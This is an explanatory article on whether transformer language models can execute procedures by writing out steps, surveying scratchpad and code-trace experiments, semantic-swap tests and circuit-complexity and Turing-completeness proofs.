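# Can a transformer language model execute procedures in its output tokens, and is it then a general-purpose processor?

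## What it means to run a procedure by writing text

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. Almost all current models use a design called the transformer. A model that writes a line, reads it back as input and then writes the next works much like a clerk doing a long sum on paper. Can a transformer carry out a procedure by writing down the steps, without a calculator or other program doing any of the work? And if it can do this for any procedure it is given, is it a general-purpose processor in the same sense as a laptop's chip? Researchers disagree on both questions, partly about the facts and partly about what the terms mean.

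### How a transformer generates text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a word, part of a word or a symbol. A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens and gives each one a number. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes what follows as a short cycle. The network processes the token sequence in one run, the forward pass, and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule uses the scores to pick one token, which the software appends to the sequence. The cycle then repeats on the longer sequence until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. This process is called autoregressive decoding. The selection rule can either take the top-scoring token every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. A little randomness does no harm in prose, but it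 is mostly a source of error in a procedure with exactly one correct next step.

In the forward pass, the model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, computes a query at every position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. The closer the match, the more information the current position receives from the earlier one. The second part, a feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately. Information from a token near the beginning of a text can therefore reach a token near the end only through attention.

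A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, put the leading models at around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. Some designs, called looped transformers, run the vectors through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes on model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its vectors twice through 22 layers, for an effective depth of 44. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that this model loops too. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique, and Raschka quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping lets a model perform more operations in sequence before it produces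 the next token, but the number is still limited, however hard the question is.

The context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, also limits the length of the text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page from September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens and replies of up to 128,000 tokens. Anthropic elsewhere equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

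### Written output as working memory

The school method for adding 147 + 255 goes from right to left, but a model that gives the answer straight away has to begin on the left. The first digit is 4 only because 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens, and 4 + 5 + 1 then carries a 1 into the hundreds. A model that writes the 4 first must have worked out both carries in a single forward pass.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that two small open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, often do not work out all the carries before writing the first digit of a sum. The models behave as if they looked only one column ahead. That is enough for 147 + 293, because the tens add up to 13 and carry regardless of the units. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units carry, and looking one column ahead cannot determine whether it is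 3 or 4. Errors clustered in cases like this. The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to recover a value from the network's internal activity. While the model was producing the first digit, the probes could recover the last digit less than 24% of the time.

Overall, the two models still got the first digit right in 95 to 98% of sums. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a rule that looks ahead only one column would score 97.4%, but their figure treats all nineteen possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a column totals 9 one time in ten, so the rule would score closer to 95%. The rule does well with two numbers because adding them seldom requires looking further ahead. With more numbers, carries get larger and one column more often leaves the carry uncertain, and the models' accuracy fell steeply.

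Now let the model write the working first:

> 7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1.
> 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1.
> 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, write 4.
> Answer: 402.

Each line needs two digits and at most one carry, all of which are already in the text when the line begins. The carry is now stored in the token sequence, where attention can retrieve it, instead of in the network's internal activity. The network itself only has to add single digits and identify the next column. Repeating the same kind of line would add much longer numbers, as long as the model keeps track of its position in them.

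A network can compute a three-digit sum in one pass, and recent models can do a good deal in one. In an informal test from September 2026, Subramani gave GPT-6 Astra 24 prompts and made it answer immediately, without writing any steps. One prompt required the model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 tries. Accuracy fell to 70% when the prompt replaced "Belgrade" with a description (the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube), to 62% when it also described the Danube by reference to the city of Ulm, and to 20% when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Astra scored zero when asked to decode a message in a letter cipher from one solved example. The sample is small, and Subramani allows that the model may reach some answers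 without going through every link internally. Still, accuracy fell with each added link, as one would expect if a pass can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps.

Boman corrects the usual picture of a scratchpad by pointing out that later forward passes work from the token history, and that the characters on the user's screen are only a rendering of it. The written steps use up context and generation time, and later passes may ignore them. The steps may also be wrong, and nothing in the history marks an error such as a bad carry.

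### Chains of thought and tool calls

Chain of thought is the general name for the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Users can ask for these steps by giving examples or adding a phrase such as "think step by step", and developers now train reasoning models to produce them by default. In Raschka's example, a model asked for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21 tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, then goes back and tries 3 and 7. Vegesna and Dahal describe the gain as extra serial steps that come from running the network longer rather than making it deeper.

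An execution trace is stricter than a chain of thought, which may skip steps, guess and double back. The trace records each successive state of a procedure as it runs, and the procedure's rules determine each next line. The written addition above is a short execution trace.

Most commercial systems also let the model get a sum right by calling a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request, other software performs the operation, and the result comes back into the conversation. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that this software runs in the customer's own application for tools the customer has defined, and on the provider's side for server tools such as code execution. If a model sends 147 + 255 to a calculator, an ordinary processor does the adding, but the digits 402 end up in the model's context just as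 they would if it had worked the sum out in writing. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell which method was used.

Token-only execution means that the model carries out a procedure by generating tokens, without an interpreter, calculator or other tool doing any step. Ordinary software still has to run the forward passes and append the tokens, and many set-ups include a context manager, a program that decides which tokens the model gets at each step. Much of the disagreement is about how much a context manager can do before it counts as part of the computer.

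### Turing machines and universality

To decide whether a system can carry out any procedure, we need a definition of "procedure" that does not depend on the design of a particular computer. Alan Turing gave one in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding a symbol; a head positioned over one square at a time; an internal state from a finite list; and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move the head one square, and which state to enter next.

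A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only one working state, "carrying". It starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves left and keeps carrying. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. For example, if the tape starts as 1011 (eleven), it becomes 1010, then 1000, then 1100 (twelve). These four strings, written one under another with the head's position marked, form an execution trace that a language model could plausibly produce.

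The Church–Turing thesis holds that if a mechanical procedure can compute something, some Turing machine can too. The thesis cannot be proved because it ties an informal idea to a formal one, but every model of computation known so far computes only what Turing machines can.

The machine that adds one does only that. A universal machine is a single Turing machine that can do the work of all the others. It takes a description of another machine on its tape, together with that machine's input, and does what that machine would have done. The ordinary computer is the practical counterpart. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, describe it as a device that people can program for arbitrary computable tasks "within its available resources". A class of systems is Turing-complete if it can compute everything that Turing machines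 can, on inputs of any length. The condition about length is demanding because a device with a fixed amount of memory will fail on some long enough input, and formal proofs about transformers have to allow for this.

### The dispute

The argument for calling such a model a computer is that executing a procedure means repeatedly producing the correct next state from the present one, and a model that writes the correct next state each time does this, whatever happens inside it. On this argument, the model is general-purpose because a user can give it a different procedure by changing the prompt. Lewandowski and colleagues go furthest. They prove that an existing public model can simulate any algorithm when its output is chained, and they conclude that the failures other researchers report are failures to find the right prompt. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic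 Parrots"?*, dispute the criticism that language models merely stitch likely patterns together. They match the transformer's parts to a computer's, with attention as the memory and the feed-forward network as the processor, and call the whole a programmable computer. Their theorem covers what the architecture can do given enough time and memory, but not which programs a given model has learned in training.

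Sceptics reply that the model only imitates computation. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that because a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, a request for steps makes it imitate the form of reasoning in its training data, which happens to accompany correct answers on many problems. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) holds that what a transformer computes does not fit the standard definitions of reasoning at all. Sceptics also point to failures on long computations. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, wrote that models capable of research-grade mathematics are nearly unable to multiply two numbers or solve a small Sudoku without outside tools, though this is strongly worded and the post goes on to offer a remedy. Another objection is that in many demonstrations a conventional program keeps the memory, repeats the steps and discards the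 mistakes, and so deserves most of the credit for the computing.

The results are mixed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a critique by Apple researchers, who reported a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, but also gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in May 2026. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) treats successes as evidence against the view that models only imitate reasoning. It argues that if the written reasoning so often reaches the conclusions deduction would, we may take it to express an underlying process of the same kind.

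Much of this concerns reasoning, however, and executing a procedure is a narrower matter. People can disagree about whether a paragraph counts as real reasoning, but the rules of the machine above determine whether 1000 is the correct successor to 1010. If an imitation gets every line right, on rules and inputs that were not in the training data and for as long as the procedure runs, it is hard to say what it lacks as an execution. The charge of imitation is therefore strongest as a prediction that the model will make errors on unfamiliar rules and long runs. Boman cautions both camps that a theorem about what an architecture can represent does not establish what a trained model has learned, and that a trained model's failure does not establish that the architecture is incapable.

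### Four questions and three meanings of "general-purpose"

Lewandowski and colleagues divide any general-purpose computational system into a directive, a processor and a memory. For a person doing sums, these are a book of instructions, the person's hand and a sheet of paper. When someone claims that a model has executed a procedure, we can ask one question about each part, and the complaint about surrounding software adds a fourth. The earlier addition example shows that the answers can differ even when the output is the same.

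| Question | The model writes the sum out | The model calls a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the procedure? | The training data, or a user who spells out the method in the prompt | The calculator's programmers |
| What performs each step? | Forward passes of the network | An ordinary processor |
| Where is the memory? | In the token sequence, within the context window | In the calculator |
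| What runs the loop and catches errors? | Decoding software repeats the passes; a wrong carry stands unless the model writes a check and spots it | The calculator's own program |

The two camps often use "general-purpose" to mean different things. It can mean that a system is universal, the property the theorems are about: in principle, it can compute anything computable, given enough time and memory. It can also mean that a system takes new instructions at run time, which is closer to what Meijer means in *Virtual Machinations* when he calls language models "end-user programmable neural computers". A system can be general-purpose in the first sense but not the second. Lewandowski and colleagues report that even networks with random, untrained weights can be universal, provided that someone first finds a suitable code for feeding symbols in and reading them out. Nobody could ask such a network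 in English to sort a list. The researchers call the ease of getting a system to do what one wants its programmability, and they argue that this is what training improves.

"General-purpose" can also mean that the system reliably carries out any instructions it is given, through to the end. A chatbot accepts instructions about almost anything but may still miss a carry in the fortieth column of a long addition. A laptop takes new programs and runs them for billions of steps without error, though it is universal only if we ignore its finite memory.

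## Models trained to write out program runs: scratchpads and code traces

A model can write out the working for 147 + 255 only if it has learned what such working looks like, and in 2021 few models had. GPT-3, then the best-known language model, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Large models often could not predict the output of a short Python program, even one that solved a task they could solve themselves. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed these failures partly to the limits of a single forward pass. They kept the network's architecture and trained models to write the intermediate steps before the answer, in a stretch of text they called a scratchpad.

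### The 2021 experiments

The first task was addition. Each scratchpad training example worked through a sum column by column, as taught in school, with the carry at the end of each line and spaces between the digits so that each became a separate token. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on nine- and ten-digit sums as well. The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could add numbers of the lengths they had trained on, and they improved steadily with size on longer sums. Models that answered directly could not do the task even at the largest size, and they failed completely on the longer sums.

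Nye and colleagues tested whether the scratchpad helped only by making the training examples more informative. They took models that had learned to write out the steps and retrained them to give only the answer. These models gained no significant advantage, so the benefit seems to depend on having the steps in the text when the model answers.

The next task was to evaluate polynomials. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the model writes −7, 7 and 5, and then the total. Here, as in addition, the training data or a few examples in the prompt supply one fixed method. The last task was more general, because the prompt contained a Python program and the model had to run whatever program it found there. This one resembles the simplest programs in the study:

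```
def f(x):
    n = 2
    while n > 0:
        n -= 1
        x *= 2
    return x
```

It doubles x twice, so f(6) is 24. The trace alternates between the current values of the variables and the line to run next. Leaving out the opening lines that call the function, it goes like this:

```
x = 6             run: n = 2
x = 6,  n = 2     run: while n > 0
x = 6,  n = 2     run: n -= 1
x = 6,  n = 1     run: x *= 2
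x = 12, n = 1     run: while n > 0
x = 12, n = 1     run: n -= 1
x = 12, n = 0     run: x *= 2
x = 24, n = 0     run: while n > 0
x = 24, n = 0     run: return x
output = 24
```

In each row, the model has to update the variables and choose the right next line. After the third test of n, for instance, it must leave the loop instead of repeating it. The program and the previous row contain all the information it needs to do both.

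| Task | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Small synthetic programs, three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Small synthetic programs, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written programs, 374 training problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Human-written programs, 17,000 more programs in training | 5.1% | 17.3% |

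The 26.5% comes from lenient scoring that accepted the wrong variable name for the final result. The model kept making that mistake and would otherwise have scored about zero. On human-written programs, a problem counted as solved only if the model got all three test inputs right. When trained on only 374 problems, the model solved fewer problems by tracing than by answering directly, though it got slightly more individual inputs right. The researchers then had the model write thousands more programs, ran them on an ordinary interpreter to get correct traces, and trained the model on those. With two more collections of code added to the training data, the model scored 26.6% and reproduced 42% of individual traces exactly.

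These results came from a model with a context window of 1,024 tokens, about a thousandth the size of the largest windows today, and Nye and colleagues tested only the 212 of 500 problems whose traces would fit. The experiment showed that one network could sometimes follow many different programs given in the prompt, and that it did better when it wrote out the run.

### Inputs longer than any in training

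The addition models went only two digits beyond their training. Since the school method works at any length, a model that has really learned it should be able to go much further. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, noticed that each line of a scratchpad is mostly a copy of the line before, just as a Turing machine's tape changes in only one square per step. So they trained a small transformer, with 150 million parameters, to copy the line and make a few small edits. In their format the letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the machine's position. The earlier sum comes out as:

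```
147+255
14h+25f (1,2)
1e+2f (1,02)
b+c (0,402)
402
```

In the second line, h and f are the 7 and 5 being added, and the brackets hold the carry and the result so far. The next line drops those two digits, marks the 4 and the 5, and updates the brackets.

The format alone was not enough, so Hou and colleagues also changed the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents where tokens stand in relation to one another. Some parts of the attention covered only the nearest few tokens, while others covered the whole text without any position information, an arrangement that earlier work had found good for copying. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy and multiplied them by one- and three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. Its window held 500 tokens, little more than two full lines of a 100-digit sum. The software discarded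 older text as it went, so the model worked from its latest lines, much as a Turing machine works from its current tape.

The claim to cover any algorithm rests on weaker evidence. Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines, each with five states and 15 symbols, and trained a transformer to predict a machine's next step. Predictions stayed almost perfect on tapes two to three times longer than in training. But this was a test of single steps, and the researchers acknowledge that errors might build up over a full run, which matters a great deal for runs of thousands of steps. They also report that results varied between training runs and that accuracy sometimes fell soon after the training length. Nor could a user hand the network a new machine in the prompt, because it had learned one machine's rule table from examples. (Other researchers have since built an interpreter directly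 into a transformer's weights.)

*The Imitation Game* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, training them on chains of thought that unroll every loop into a sequence of small steps. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2024) gives a theoretical result that even very simple linear predictors can approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, provided they train on suitable written steps. This suggests that the written format can matter more than the network, and that much of the procedure comes from whoever wrote the steps.

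### General models and unfamiliar code

Ordinary chat models are not trained to write out program runs in a special format. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, asked six of them, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to simulate short programs without an interpreter. The researchers varied one feature of the programs at a time to see which ones lowered accuracy.

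Longer programs reduced accuracy mainly when each line depended on earlier ones. The weaker models broke down within ten instructions. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were fairly reliable on sequences of additions, subtractions and assignments, and they lost no accuracy on programs with up to nine independent loops. GPT-4 did well when only a few lines affected the answer, and worse as those lines came closer to making up the whole program. Most errors occurred when a model gave only the result, without a trace. This was true of more than 95% of GPT-4's errors.

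Nested loops were harder. Three nested loops of ten passes each take only a few lines to write, but the innermost line runs a thousand times. Accuracy fell steeply once programs had more than two levels of nesting. GPT-4 still beat Llama 3 on these programs, apparently because, judging by the logs, it often produced the final number from a pattern instead of working through the loops. When the prompt contained several equivalent programs and stated that their results should agree, GPT-4 did no better and GPT-3.5 did much worse.

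GPT-3.5 did well at sorting the longest lists, which had 40 numbers, while writing considerably less than it did for shorter ones. It had stopped simulating the algorithm and was just outputting a sorted list, which La Malfa and colleagues call "lazy execution". The answers were often right, but they are not evidence that the model executed the algorithm. With this shortcut, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tended to make mistakes on long lists that contained repeated numbers.

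The researchers then altered five well-known algorithms slightly, removing the function names and keeping the length and complexity the same. For example, they changed a function for the Fibonacci sequence, which adds the previous two numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), to return the Padovan sequence, which adds the numbers two and three places back (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3). They also made a sorting routine sort in descending order. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were accurate on the originals and much worse on the variants, as if they had recognised the algorithm instead of following the code. Telling the models to simulate every line and report the trace after each pass helped slightly in almost every case. La Malfa and colleagues concluded that models could not yet reliably simulate digital devices.

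### Training on traces at scale

Those models had seen far more code than records of code running. Meta's Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025) has 32 billion parameters and trained on both. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes it as the first openly available model to learn from Python traces on a large scale during mid-training, the stage between general training and final tuning. The traces came from more than 120 million functions, as well as contest solutions and the tests of real software projects. Their format is close to the one from 2021, with a snapshot of the variables followed by the next line of code, but two dots replace any value that has not changed.

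Meta measured the effect with a smaller model on CruxEval, a test in which the model must give the output of Python functions 3 to 13 lines long. Adding traces to the training data raised accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's success rate at fixing bugs in real software barely changed (18.6% before, 18.4% after), so running code and repairing it seem to be partly separate skills.

The full-sized model scored 87.7% on CruxEval when it wrote a strict trace and 94.3% when it reasoned freely in prose, which took more than twice as many tokens. Before its final round of reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), traces scored higher, at 87.3% to 83.3% for prose, so the extra training mainly improved prose reasoning. In prose, a model can skip repetitive passes through a loop or check a doubtful value, so the higher score does not show stricter execution.

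*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where the strict traces go wrong. Some run out of tokens because the model has to write a new snapshot after every line. Of the wrong answers on CruxEval, 73% involved strings, though strings made up only 46% of the outputs. To find out why, Rahmani tested the model on nested functions. At five levels deep, it was right every time on numbers, lists and five other data types, with ten examples of each, but only 25% of the time on strings. It got the same string functions right 95.3% of the time when they appeared singly, which would give about 79% for five in a row if the errors were independent. Rahmani attributes the string failures to the tokeniser. For example, "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but that token doesn't appear in the tokenised form of "a-.-.b", so a model told to split the string at "-." may not find the place.

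A further test used programs that only shuffle the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because the model updated the variables correctly but then wrote the wrong next command, even though the program was in the prompt and had no loops. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. The model could therefore update the variables well, but an outside program was doing part of a processor's job by deciding what to run next.

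### Current models on real programs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests newer general models, with tools switched off, on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case has a short run and a long run of the same code. In one contest program, a loop repeats five times in the short run and 1,002 times in the long run. The model must give the final output of both runs and, for the long run, the values of certain variables partway through the loop and just after it.

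The best performer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which already had a successor in GPT-6 Astra.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Short run, output | Long run, output | Long run, values inside the loop | Long run, values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| Minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The gap between the rows is the scratchpad effect again, five years later and on much harder programs, although the study had no access to the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. The fall from left to right is harder to interpret because a longer input also changes the values and the path through the code. On a routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library, the same model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and none of the 60 about intermediate values.

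Even a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. The long input in the contest example is "01" repeated 501 times, so a model could notice the pattern and calculate the total without going through 1,002 passes. The study states that accuracy cannot distinguish a model that simulates each update from one that finds a formula or recognises the algorithm.

### Following the rules or recalling similar programs

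These results could mean that the model applies the meaning of each line in turn, or that it has seen many similar programs and reproduces their usual output. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) try to make recall harder by asking both what a program does with a given input and how to change the input so that the program does something else. This is a better test of whether a model understands the program, but a model might answer both questions through insight into the code, without executing any of it.

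An experiment by Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, separates the readings much more cleanly, because it changes the language instead of the program. The prompt contains a program in a small C-like language along with the formal rules that define every symbol. In one version the rules swap familiar meanings, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than". In another, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols. The researchers first confirmed that most of the models could read the rules, by having them match rules to descriptions in English. The models then had to give the final values of the variables. These are the results for some of the eleven models on short human-written programs:

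| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

A model that recalls what such a program normally produces will usually be wrong once the meanings change. Gemini's 98% is therefore very hard to explain as recall, and it is the best evidence among these studies that a language model can execute rules it has just been given.

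A model that always treats + as addition will fail the swapped test even if it executes ordinary code faithfully, one line at a time, just as a chip with addition wired in would. The low scores therefore don't show that the models can't execute programs. DeepSeek's model scored 77% when the symbols were new to it, so it could use the supplied rules when they didn't conflict with meanings it had already learned. Its 3% on the swapped test does show that a user can't freely reprogram it, which counts against calling it general-purpose in the sense of taking any instructions at run time.

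Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked models for a much shorter answer: whether a program will run or hit an error such as division by zero, and which rule it breaks. They also chose new symbols that are each a single token, to keep tokenisation from interfering. Open coding models still did especially poorly when the meanings changed, so the length of the answer cannot be the whole explanation. The study did not include closed models such as Gemini.

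Gemini's success had limits. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Thimmaiah and colleagues found that it scored 69% with the usual meanings and 39% with swapped ones. They also asked for complete traces of the short programs, naming every formal rule applied at each step. Gemini got 32% of these entirely right with the usual meanings and 35% with swapped ones, the highest score of any model. Because swapping the meanings did not lower its score on this task, familiarity with the usual meanings cannot explain why it failed on about two-thirds of the traces. The more likely cause is the difficulty of keeping a long, exact record.

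## Proofs that written steps give a transformer the power of a Turing machine

The experiments with program traces measured what particular models had learned, whereas theorists have mostly studied what a transformer could compute if someone chose its weights by hand. They found that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate tokens can solve only a limited class of problems, and that one that writes enough of them can compute anything a Turing machine can. Each proof assumes certain conditions, and the models people use are far from meeting some of them.

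### The limit on a single pass

Researchers usually measure the power of a forward pass by comparing it with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each take 0s and 1s as input and output a single 0 or 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results and gives the definitions. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem with inputs of any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by a family of circuits whose depth stays constant as inputs get longer, whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length, and whose gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT can take any number of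 inputs.

The proof that a forward pass stays within this class replaces each layer with a small circuit that does the same arithmetic. These circuits need MAJORITY gates because attention averages over many tokens. Since the number of layers is fixed, the stacked circuits still have constant depth. The proof lets the network's numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough bits to represent a position in the text. Real models use a constant 16 or 32 bits. For constant precision, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*: a class called AC0, whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. Such circuits cannot even determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

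Tracking the order of five cups through a long list of instructions, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last cup to the front", is probably outside TC0. Anyone who follows the list in order has to remember only the current arrangement. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this task is as hard as any in NC1, a class whose circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as is widely believed but unproved, no transformer of fixed depth can do the task in one pass for lists of every length. In August 2026 it was still not known even whether TC0 contains every problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

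Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Models that had to answer immediately usually scored about 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each instruction could solve it. Control models were trained to predict all the intermediate arrangements but never received them as input. They also failed, so the extra training signal alone cannot explain the gain.

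The theoretical limit matters less for lists of practical length, because a network can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements take ten rounds and a million take twenty, which might fit into a hundred layers if the network learned the method. Li and colleagues also tested repeated squaring (square a number, keep the remainder after division by a prime, and repeat) and working out a circuit's output gate by gate. Researchers believe that these tasks, unlike combining rearrangements, require a long sequence of steps. Writing the steps also helped greatly on these tasks, especially in shallow networks.

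Written steps get around the limit in the same way as the written carries in the addition example, because each result becomes input to a new pass through all the layers. This also explains why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots instead of its working did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave it more passes but stored no intermediate results.

### Simulating a Turing machine token by token

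The tape of a Turing machine can grow far beyond what a transformer could store in its vectors. Most of the proofs deal with this by having the model write down only the changes. For each step of the machine, the model writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. *Transformers with intermediate steps*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, merges several published proofs into a version that one can follow by hand. In each forward pass, the network does three things:

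1. It adds up all the moves so far to find the square the head is on.
2. It finds the latest token that wrote on that square and takes the symbol from there. If there is none, it takes the symbol from the original input.
3. It applies the machine's rule for the current state and symbol, and outputs the result as the next token.

The earlier machine that adds one to a binary number again starts with 1011 on the tape. The squares are numbered 1 to 4 from the left, and the head starts on square 4. In this version, the machine continues after writing its final 1 so that the head visits a square twice. It enters a state called "returning" and moves right without changing the digits.

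| Step | Head position | Where the symbol comes from | Symbol read | Token written | Tape now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Input | 1 | carrying, 0, left | 1010 |
| 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Input | 1 | carrying, 0, left | 1000 |
| 3 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | Input | 0 | returning, 1, right | 1100 |
| 4 | 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 3 | Token from step 2 | 0 | returning, 0, right | 1100 |

The last column shows the tape only for the reader, since the model never writes it out. In step 4, the third symbol of the input is still a 1, but the token from step 2 has replaced it with a 0 on the tape.

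Attention can do both the adding and the searching. Giving every earlier token equal weight produces the average move, and a further operation undoes the division by the number of tokens to recover the sum. For the search, the score must be highest for tokens that wrote on the head's current square. If the head is on square *h* and an earlier token wrote on square *k*, the score *k*(2*h* − *k*) works because it equals *h*² − (*h* − *k*)², which is highest when *k* = *h*. In step 4, *h* is 3, and the earlier tokens, which wrote on squares 4, 3 and 2, score 8, 9 and 8. Later tokens also get a bonus of at most one half, which selects the latest of several writes on the same square but is too small to raise a write on another square above it. The feed-forward network then only has to apply a rule table of fixed size.

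The millionth step takes no more layers than the first, so the fixed depth is no longer an obstacle. But every head position depends on all the moves before it, so a model that wrote "left" instead of "right" just once would then read the wrong squares. This cannot happen in the proofs, because the correct token always gets the top score and the model always picks it.

### What a given number of steps buys

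Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave one of the earliest such simulations in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019; journal version 2021). Their transformer has a bounded number of parameters and no external memory. It differs from ordinary transformers in that its attention scores are non-standard, it has no layer normalisation (a routine rescaling of the vectors), and its encoding of the *i*-th position contains the number *i* itself, which grows without limit.

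Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, managed without these features. They represent a square's number as a vector of four values, built so that dividing by the number of tokens makes no difference and two vectors match perfectly only if the numbers are equal. Their proof has conditions of its own. The main one is hard attention, which goes entirely to the top-scoring tokens in equal shares, whereas the softmax attention in real models gives every token at least a little weight. Each token may attend only to the tokens before it and not to itself, normalisation may act on a selected part of a vector, and precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Under these conditions, the power of the transformer depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length *n*:

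| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that a Turing machine can solve with about log *n* squares of working tape |
| About *n* | Simulate any finite-state machine, which covers the five cups, and run any Turing machine that takes about *n* steps |
| About *n*² | Determine whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another |
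| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a problem for which it would help. Li and colleagues explain that a circuit can try every possible value of such a short scratchpad in parallel and keep the consistent one, without getting deeper as the input grows. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the scratchpad might hold ten bits, which have only 1,024 possible values.

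Written steps never let a transformer compute something that a Turing machine can't, because a Turing machine can simulate them. Simulating *t* written steps takes roughly *t*² Turing machine steps, since the transformer looks back over all the earlier tokens at each step.

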